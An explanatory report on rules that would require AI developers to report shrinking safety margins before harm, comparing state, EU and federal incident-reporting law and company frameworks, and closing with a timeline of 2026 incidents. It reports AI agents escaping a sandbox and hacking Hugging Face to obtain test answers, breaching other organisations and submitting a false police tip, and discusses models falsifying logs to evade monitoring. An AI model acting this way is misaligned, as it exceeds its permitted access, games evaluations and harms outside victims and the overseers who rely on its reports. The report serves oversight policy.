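# Pre-committed reporting triggers for safety-margin breaches in AI development

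## What is a safety margin, and what does a reporting trigger do?

A pre-committed reporting trigger is a rule, set in advance, that requires an organisation to tell someone, usually a regulator, when it comes within a stated distance of a danger it has agreed to avoid. The report is due before any harm has occurred. Nuclear operators and banks work under such rules, but developers of advanced AI mostly do not, because the AI laws now in force chiefly require reports of events that have already happened.

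Suppose a bridge is rated for 40 tonnes. That is the **limit**, the level the owner has agreed not to exceed. The owner weighs every lorry before it crosses, and the heaviest weight is the **indicator**, which shows how close the bridge is to its limit. The **safety margin** is the difference between the two. If the heaviest reading this month is 31 tonnes, the margin is 9 tonnes. Part of any margin is an allowance for error. If the scale can be wrong by 2 tonnes either way, that lorry may weigh 33 tonnes, and the owner can count on a margin of only 7. Now suppose the owner must report every load above 30 tonnes to the highways authority. This rule is a **margin trigger**. It applies whenever the margin falls below 10 tonnes, so the owner must report the 31-tonne reading even though the lorry crossed safely and broke no weight restriction.

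According to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, nuclear engineers use "safety margin" in a narrower and a wider sense. In the narrower sense, a plant has an adequate margin if a cautious prediction of some variable stays under the regulator's criterion in the accidents that the plant's design must withstand. The wider sense also includes any comparison between an indication of the plant's performance and a limit that it must not exceed. The wider sense is the one that applies to AI.

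In AI development, the organisation concerned is a **frontier developer**, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law defines the cutoff differently). Many of these companies have a **safety framework**, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have followed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Most frameworks are based on a **capability threshold**, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

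### Harm, near misses, margins and pauses

Discussions of safety reporting often run together four duties that have different causes and different consequences.

| Duty | What sets it off | On the bridge | In AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of harm | Injury or damage has occurred | A 45-tonne lorry breaks the deck | Criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's network |
| Report of a near miss | An event could have caused harm but did not | A 43-tonne lorry crosses and the deck holds | A thief copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and police recover them unused |
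| Report of a shrinking margin | The indicator comes within a stated distance of the limit | The heaviest lorry weighs 31 tonnes | A model still in training scores close to a capability threshold on a test of weapons knowledge |
| Duty to pause | The indicator reaches a level at which work must stop | The owner closes the bridge to lorries at 38 tonnes | The developer halts training until stronger safeguards are ready |

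Reports of harm and reports of near misses both depend on an **event trigger**, a rule that applies once a defined incident has happened. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, likewise reserve the word "incident" for near misses and harm events. They put two stages before it: a hazard, which is a condition in the system itself, and a situation, in which the hazard has met an outside environment. A shrinking margin also belongs before the incident, though it is not quite a hazard. A hazard is typically a flaw that someone finds, whereas a margin is a number that someone tracks, and it can shrink without any flaw, as when the lorries crossing a bridge get heavier.

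Near misses are the easiest events to mistake for shrinking margins, because neither involves harm. Reports of near misses are still valuable. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a hospital that collected only serious cases would have learned from very few incidents. But a near-miss rule applies only after something has gone wrong and luck has prevented harm.

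Some event triggers fire before harm has spread, though they still report an event. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a short list of events, including the theft of model weights, should set off an immediate alarm whether or not anyone can confirm harm. The proposal is modeled on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must notify it of a single case of smallpox. The paper also describes "tolerance-based monitoring", which is closer to a margin trigger. It comes from finance, where firms track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed an agreed tolerance. It differs from a margin trigger because its indicator measures harm already under way.

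Unlike a duty to report, which informs other people, a duty to pause restricts what the developer may do. Company frameworks have often tied both duties to the same threshold, but there are good reasons to separate them.

### Why the reporting level sits below the stopping level

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) makes the case most clearly in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She considers a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. She recommends that technical teams report specified capabilities to the project's leaders at levels below those that pose unacceptable risk, with a "significant buffer" between the capability level that triggers a report and the one that triggers a pause. She gives no figure for the buffer. Her reports go to leaders within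 a hypothetical government project, whereas a private company would report to an outside authority, but the reasons for a buffer apply in both settings.

One reason is that an early report leaves time to act. If the heaviest lorries gain 2 tonnes a year, a report at 30 tonnes gives the authority five years to strengthen the bridge or find another route, and a report at 39 gives it six months. AI developers cannot count on such steady growth. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that new capabilities can surprise even the people who build the models and that future improvements may come in jumps. This uncertainty is a reason for a wide buffer. Even with a wide buffer, though, a large enough jump between two tests would take a model past both the reporting level and the stopping level at once.

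Measurement is another. A test can understate what a model can do, because the model may perform better when someone prompts it differently, trains it a little further or gives it more tools. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a buffer for safeguards that allows for some of this uncertainty: the developer acts when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near, without waiting until it is clearly present. Nuclear plants have a comparable sequence. In the guidance of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), alarms alert the operators first, automatic safety systems act next, and both come before the safety limit itself. If the plant passes that limit all the same, the operators should shut the reactor down and restart it only after an evaluation and formal approval. (The alarms sound in the control room, so they are warnings to the operator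 and not yet reports to anyone outside.)

The last reason is that when a single finding both informs the world and halts the company, the people responsible for making it have a motive not to. Under Anthropic's earlier framework, declaring that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow its work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the replacement, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026 that he had felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the capabilities in question. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Karnofsky was defending a change he had pushed for, but Williams and Freund, writing from outside the company, also find that tying so much to a declaration risks creating perverse incentives. A company has less reason to avoid making a report that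 does not require a pause, though it may still have some if investors or regulators would react badly.

A reporting level can also be too low. Wei and Heim warn that reports of doubtful value can then overwhelm the people who receive them. If an ordinary lorry weighs 25 tonnes, a trigger at 20 tonnes would produce a report for every ordinary lorry, and the highways authority would learn only that the road was open.

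### Fixing the rule in advance

A bridge owner who sets the reporting level at 30 tonnes before the bridge opens does not yet know whether the first heavy lorry will belong to a stranger or to the best customer, so the owner has to choose the number based on the bridge alone. An owner who instead promises to use good judgement and report when the loads look worrying may already know whose lorry it is when deciding. Several AI developers who agreed on a common level in advance would be in a similar position to the first owner, since none of them could be sure whose model would reach it first.

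The Carnegie Endowment essay makes a related argument about "if-then commitments", which are promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability. People can agree on such a promise without agreeing on how near the danger is. Those who think the danger is imminent expect the promise to bring safeguards soon, while those who think it is remote expect the promise to require little more than the testing.

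A fixed number also removes discretion when people are most tempted to misuse it. By the time the scale reads 31, somebody has a delivery to make and reasons to treat this load as a special case. Wei and Heim report that when the US road-safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents car manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they had anything to do with safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same problem the regulator had identified. The IAEA guards against this by asking operators to word each operating limit so that anyone can tell whether a breach has occurred.

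There is some evidence from AI that rules fixed in advance change what a company does. Anthropic (2026) credits its if-then framework with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, as part of safeguards it activated in May 2025. This is a company's assessment of its own policy, but a fairly candid one that also lists what went wrong.

People who set a rule in advance may pick the wrong danger or the wrong measure of it. A bridge's 40-tonne weight limit does not protect it when a flood washes the soil from under its piers. Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, less than two and a half years after the first version. It added a category for "high-stakes sabotage", the risk that a model with access to sensitive assets could interfere with the training or use of its successors, and removed radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic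 also found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies have not resolved the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the studies end.

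Karnofsky calls rigid commitments a "double-edged sword" because they make it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it guessed the future correctly, but harder to do the right thing if it guessed badly. He worries, for example, that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights drew effort away from duller security work that mattered as much. A separate weakness is that a company can rewrite a promise it has made only to itself. Anthropic did this when it revised its policy and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

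Most of this experience concerns rules that required burdensome action, so it is weaker evidence against a rule that requires only a report. An unnecessary pause may cause a company to fall behind its rivals, whereas an unnecessary report takes staff time and possibly causes some embarrassment. Ambiguity is also less of a problem, because the trigger can be based on the test score itself, so nobody has to decide whether the model is dangerous before the report is due. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers voluntarily published this kind of information in 2025, announcing that new models had set off early-warning alerts or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed.

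The objection that a trigger may track the wrong danger is harder to answer. A highways authority that receives no reports of heavy lorries may conclude that a bridge is safe while the river is eroding its foundations. The best available remedy is to let the rule change, but only by a set procedure. The IAEA recommends that operators review their limits periodically even if nothing in the plant has changed, and that temporary changes to a limit receive at least as much assessment and approval as permanent ones. An operator who follows this advice cannot relax a limit without review when it becomes inconvenient.

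### What only the developer can see

A highways authority that distrusts a vehicle's owner can weigh the vehicle itself at the roadside. It is much harder for an outsider to examine an AI model that a company is still training or uses only internally. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that serious risks could arise at these stages, through theft of the model, misuse by the people developing it or a loss of human control, and that the technical teams working with the model would be the first to know.

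Gomez and colleagues argue that for most types of AI incident, the early signs of danger are visible almost only to developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them. They call this general problem "detection asymmetry". Their view is based on applying a set of escalation criteria to ten documented incidents, and they acknowledge that the sample was small and the process involved judgement calls. Outsiders detected two of these incidents. Security researchers found the exposed database of a platform for AI agents, and intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered a Russian influence campaign that no amount of data from developers would have revealed. Both incidents, however, had left traces outside any AI developer's systems. Test results for an unreleased model leave no such traces unless the developer shares them, so the asymmetry is probably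 greater for safety margins than for incidents.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with aviation, where regulators may inspect new aircraft technology, and with finance, where they have privileged access to new products. Without similar information about AI, regulators have often been caught off guard. For example, early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, the broad class that includes today's chatbots. The public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when the paper was written, but it covered tangible harms from systems already in use and left out anticipated risks and near misses. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers also report evidence of dangerous capabilities, whether or not an incident has followed.

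A developer may see its model give advice on making a weapon but have no way to learn what the user did next. The police or a hospital may see an injury without knowing about the conversation that preceded it. A rule that requires confirmed harm therefore makes the developer judge something it cannot observe, whereas a margin trigger can depend entirely on measurements the developer takes itself.

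## Which AI rules already require a report, and do any respond to a shrinking margin?

No AI law now in force requires a developer to report that a measured risk has come within a set distance of a limit, and New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, won't either. California, New York and the European Union all have event triggers, which require developers to report incidents. All three also require some reports when nothing has gone wrong, but these depend on the calendar, the release of a model or the amount of computing used to train it. The nearest thing to a margin trigger is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign it agree to revise a risk report and send the regulator the new version if their case for calling a model acceptably safe is no longer sound.

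| Rule | What fires it | Kind of trigger | Reporting clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incident report | A "critical safety incident", which in most cases means that someone has come to harm | Event | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or a public safety agency for the 24-hour notice | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
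| New York RAISE Act, incident report | The same | Event | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; police or a public safety agency for the 24-hour notice | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
| Both states, summaries of risk from internal use | A date | Calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The same state offices | The same |
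| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Training computing passes 10^25 operations, or the developer learns that it will | Computing threshold | Two weeks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | A serious incident | Event | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same |
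| EU Code of Practice, revised model report | Grounds to think the case for acceptable risk is "materially undermined" | Closest to a margin trigger | Five business days after the developer confirms the revision | AI Office | None for breaking the Code as such |
| US federal practices of October 2026 | A control incident or near miss | Event | None | NIST and the NSA | None |

### What counts as an incident in California and New York

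California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of its wording. Both laws cover frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Both place extra duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

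Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident". In the full text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the term covers these events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
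- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

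These definitions leave out most of what the previous section called near misses. If a thief copies a model's weights and the police recover them unused, the developer owes California no incident report, because nobody has died or been injured. The developer also owes no report when a model scores close to a capability threshold on a test of weapons knowledge, or even far above it, because the definitions don't count an ability as an incident until somebody uses it.

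This trigger is narrower than the legislature's stated purpose suggests. The findings in SB 53 describe incident reporting as a way for the government to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, and New York's findings use similar words. But except for the deception clause, the definition applies only after those capabilities have hurt someone or destroyed something.

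SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. This protection applies even if no incident has occurred, so an employee who watched a safety margin disappear might be free to report it when the company had no duty to. But employees are not required to report, and they are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial.

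### When a model deceives its developer

The deception clause is the only part of the definition that does not require harm. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which is much narrower than excluding all behaviour during testing. If a developer is testing how well a model can hack, and the model falsifies its logs to hide its actions from the monitoring system, the exclusion should not apply, since the test was meant to measure hacking. The exclusion does apply if the developer built the test to see whether the model would falsify its logs, however worrying the result.

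The exclusion makes sense because developers and outside evaluators provoke deception on purpose to find out when it occurs. A duty to report each success would discourage this testing and flood the state with reports about staged situations. But these tests are also where a developer would see a tendency to deceive growing from one model to the next. If last year's model falsified its logs in 2% of such tests and this year's does so in 20%, the safety margin has shrunk considerably, yet the incident rule does not require the developer to report the change.

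Even when the exclusion does not apply, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Only this part of the definition refers to a change in the level of risk, but it gives no figure for the change and leaves the developer to judge whether it was material. A developer could reasonably conclude that a model's false log entry inside a sealed test environment did not make 50 deaths more likely. The clause also requires deception, so it would arguably not cover an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) that left its test environment through an open gap without hiding anything.

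### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report and New York gives them 72 hours, but when the period starts may matter as much as its length. California counts from "discovering the critical safety incident", in the codified text at Counsel Stack, and the statute does not define discovery. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has.

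If an engineer finds logs on 1 March that make an incident likely, and investigators confirm it on 20 March, the New York report is due on 4 March. In California the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, which would make the report due on 4 April. A state lawyer would disagree, but the wording allows the argument. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises companies to record when they learned the relevant facts and who assessed them, and not to assume that a New York report can wait until an investigation ends.

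In both states, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, after discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This notice does not replace the 72-hour report to the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

In each report, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. It may amend the report later, so it does not need a full explanation before filing. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised, combined figures once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Either state may share a report with other parts of government.

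Only the attorney general can seek penalties for failing to report, and only against large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report incidents but faces no fine under these provisions for failing to do so.

### Reports that follow the calendar

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. These summaries cover the models that outsiders find hardest to examine. A series of them might well reveal a shrinking margin, for example if one quarter's assessment placed a model far below a capability threshold and the next placed it just below.

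The state may not learn this for months, however. Both laws require a summary every three months by default, and the National Law Review reports that New York's current guidance makes each one due within 30 days after the end of the calendar quarter. A company that finished a troubling assessment on 2 January could therefore wait until 30 April to file the summary. California lets the developer set a different "reasonable schedule" by informing the state in writing, whereas in New York the office must agree to the change.

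Neither law lists what a summary must contain. A developer could write that it had assessed the risks and found them acceptable, without giving a test score, a threshold or the distance between them. The office might object to such a thin summary, but it would have no statutory list to cite.

A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new frontier model. If the company has already used the model internally for months, the summaries may come long after the result that mattered.

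Both laws require large developers to create most of what a margin trigger would need. Developers' safety frameworks must describe how they define and assess dangerous-capability thresholds, which may have several tiers. They must also describe how they assess the risk that a model used internally will get around its oversight. But neither law requires a report when a model approaches or passes one of these thresholds.

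### New York's earlier wording and its power to add more

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in 2025 defined a "safety incident" more broadly. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the term covered known critical harm and certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including the theft or escape of model weights, autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

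That version would have covered the thief whom the police caught in time, if the theft was evidence of increased risk. It would also have covered a failed safeguard that nobody had exploited yet, which is closer to reporting a lost safety margin. The trigger was still an event, because something had to be stolen, act or fail. A safeguard that blocked 99% of dangerous requests in January and 90% in June would not clearly have "failed" at any point between those months.

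The amending bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced this text with California's definition. It also gave the state one power that California's statute does not mention. Under section 1429 of the bill, the office that runs the law "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that these would promote safety and transparency. The section's examples are modest, such as follow-up information after an incident and copies of safety frameworks, but they are not exhaustive. The office could therefore at least argue that it may require a notice when a test result nears a threshold. A developer might reply that the legislature considered a broader duty and removed it.

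The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has so far concentrated on registration. It opened its portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the Illinois law adds independent audits of compliance. Auditors might see a shrinking margin that the state does not, but their job is to check whether the company followed the rules, which do not require it to report the margin.

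### The European Union's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act comes nearer to requiring a warning in advance. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

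Those last words mean that the duty can begin before training ends. Companies plan large training runs and reserve the computing well beforehand, so they usually know how much computation a run will use before it ends. A developer that commits to a run of 3 × 10^25 operations should notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing the run will be that large, even if the model will not be finished for months.

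The duty resembles a margin trigger in that the number is fixed in advance, the developer can measure the quantity itself, and the duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. But 10^25 operations is not a limit in the sense used here, because the developer has not agreed to stay below it. A model that passes it becomes subject to more duties. Training compute is also an indirect measure of danger, since two models trained with the same amount may have very different abilities. The notice is also due only once, so a company that has already notified the Commission of a model does not have to send another notice under Article 52 when that model learns to do something alarming.

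### Serious incidents and the "safety margin" in the EU Code

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report events called serious incidents without undue delay. These are events that lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

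The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as one way for developers to comply, defines "undue delay" with specific deadlines. Developers that sign it have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from the day they become aware of their model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough. Theft of model weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. A company whose weights were stolen and recovered unused would therefore have to report the theft within five days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but would not have to report it to California.

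The Code also uses the term "safety margin". Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. When it compares the model with these criteria, it must include a margin because the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have understated what it can do, and the safeguards may be weaker than they looked. This margin corresponds to the 2-tonne allowance for an inaccurate scale in the bridge example. The Code gives no figure for it and states only that it should be appropriate to the risk.

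Measure 4.1 does not itself require anyone to report the loss of this margin, but another part of the Code may lead to a report. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a model report that justifies the decision to go ahead. The report must include details of the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the signatory later has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined", it must revise the report and send it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the revision.

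Of these rules, this one comes closest to a margin trigger. For example, a developer might learn that a new way of prompting its model raises the model's score on a biology test enough to nearly eliminate the safety margin. Although no incident has occurred, the reason for calling the model safe no longer holds, so the developer should tell the AI Office.

The Code's reporting rule falls short of a full margin trigger for several reasons. The signatory decides whether its justification has been materially undermined, and a margin could fall by half without meeting that description. The five-day deadline starts only when the revised report is confirmed, so a company could spend two months on the revision without missing it, though the Code expects the work to take a reasonable time. A model that a company keeps for its own use may never have a model report. The Code also binds only its signatories.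 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can choose how, and the Act doesn't require them to keep a safety margin.

### US federal guidance without a federal duty

In September 2026 CNA reported that no broad federal rule required AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that had not yet caused concrete harm. Some general laws may apply to particular incidents. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. That rule protects shareholders, so it may not cover a test result that alarms the company's biologists but has no immediate effect on its finances.

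On 16 October 2026, NIST (the federal technical standards agency), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the federal civilian cybersecurity agency) published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. Their document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because of a recent executive order described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term does not imply that the systems are more intelligent than people.

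The definitions are broader than those in state law. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator imposed to define its task or keep it under human oversight. The incident need not involve injury or deception. An agent that sends unauthorised messages to outsiders or makes an unauthorised financial transaction would qualify. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so if a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, that is an ordinary security problem, not a control incident.

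The document also defines an "SI control near-miss", an event in which an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not occur. One example might be an agent that found a way out of its test environment but did not use it. This is the earliest point at which any of the American texts calls for a report, but the trigger is still a single event. If a company's agents found such openings in one test in a thousand last year and one in fifty this year, the company would have individual near misses to report but no duty to report the trend.

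The practices recommend that organisations share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA notes that this sharing is voluntary, although companies must still meet their existing legal duties. The practices set no deadline or penalty. They also recommend that a company start or resume a training run only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. That decision might depend on a safety margin, but the practices leave it to the company.

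Both state laws let the office that receives incident reports accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rule, if the federal text is at least substantially equivalent. The October practices would probably not qualify, since they set no reporting deadline. NIST may develop them further. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise the agency's main guidance on incidents and to examine what AI reporting should contain.

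The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump created to deal with AI, warned companies in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The group did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting.

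The legal force of the warning is therefore doubtful. The warning does not define a delay in hours or days, so it would be hard to show that a company had delayed. It may still influence companies, since they want government contracts and the officials who issued it include the Director of National Intelligence and a defence undersecretary. The undersecretary, Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other problems. The problems named are all events, although "other problems" could in principle include a test result.

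### Proposals to widen the duty

Members of Congress have introduced several bills. One that CNA describes would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor calls it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". It would apply after a model had behaved dangerously but before harm occurred. A Senate bill that The Vanguard USA mentions would give the Pentagon's large AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents.

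California may go further. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert group's recommendations, which Random Lengths News summarises. They include wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state instead of the companies, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order the emergency shutdown of a model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

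Wider incident reporting could only mean a longer list of events. The other recommendations would do more for safety margins. If the state set the limits and independent testers measured how close each model came to them, someone outside the company would know the margin without waiting for the company to report it. A cap on AI that designs its successors would also be an actual limit, and the state could require a warning before a company reached it. For now these are recommendations, and the legislature would have to write most of them into law.

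### What the companies promise in their own frameworks

A company could promise in its safety framework to tell the government more than the law requires. Developers' promises to do this are mostly weak, and they take effect when the threshold is reached or crossed.

Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold, a test result low enough to give warning before a model reaches one of its capability thresholds. When a model sets off the alert, the company draws up a response plan. This is a margin trigger, but it operates only inside the company. Under the wording it adopted in February 2025, DeepMind aims "to share information with appropriate government authorities" only later, if a model has reached a capability threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and where sharing would help the development of safe AI. A model could therefore pass the threshold without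 any report to government if DeepMind trusted its own safeguards and considered the risk mitigated.

In 2025, Anthropic's framework was firmer. The company wrote that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than its baseline safeguards. This commitment wasn't qualified with "aim to", and it applied whether or not the risk had been mitigated. But Anthropic itself decided when a model needed stronger protection, and it set no deadline for notifying the government.

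In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI commits to publishing its capability test results and the reasoning behind its decision when it releases a model. If the model has passed the threshold OpenAI calls "High", the company also commits to publishing information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise these disclosures. Because they accompany a release, they give no early warning about a model that is still in training or that only OpenAI's staff can use.

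These promises matter more under SB 53 because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to comply with its own framework. New York will have a similar power from January. If a company wrote that it would notify the state within five days whenever a model scored above a stated level on a stated test, that promise would become an enforceable margin trigger without new legislation. A promise that the company "aims" to share information would be much harder to enforce. The company could also remove a firm promise before it became inconvenient, but SB 53 would require it to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, so the public would learn of the removal.

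## What did the incidents of 2026 show about who reports and when?

In 2026, AI agents that companies were training or testing broke into other organisations' computers, took over a website, and sent forms to a police tip line and the US State Department. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that none of the breakouts clearly met California's threshold for a mandatory report, which New York and Illinois will share from January. Victims, outside researchers, journalists and a government testing body revealed some of the incidents, and the developers volunteered others. Many of the reports came late. Sometimes the developer did not know what its agents had done, so a duty to report would have made no difference, but in other cases it knew and did not disclose it.

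| Incident | When it happened | When the developer detected it | When authorities or victims heard from the developer | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July, after irregular activity in May | EU regulators by 21 July | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September | September |
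| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Two months in spring | Unclear, but weeks before 5 September | EU regulators, date undisclosed | Early September |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | About 23 July | EU regulators before 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic model files US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Unclear | By 9 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

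### The Hugging Face breach

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI was measuring how well agents built on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents got out and hacked Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without anyone instructing them to.

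Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the breach to 9 July, while OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI told the European Commission before it told the public, according to an official in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

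OpenAI reported the breach within about a day of learning that the agents were its own. But the victim had found the breach first and had made it public four days before OpenAI realised its agents were involved.

The delay is much longer if counted from the first warning signs. In September the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the breach with OpenAI's permission, but the company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore cannot show what OpenAI saw in May or whether it should have acted then.

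### Incidents that developers did not notice

The false police tip has the clearest dates. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

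Nobody noticed the tip for 72 days, and it then went unreported for another nine. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but a legal deadline could have shortened only the last nine days. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied, Anthropic would have had to report by 1 October.

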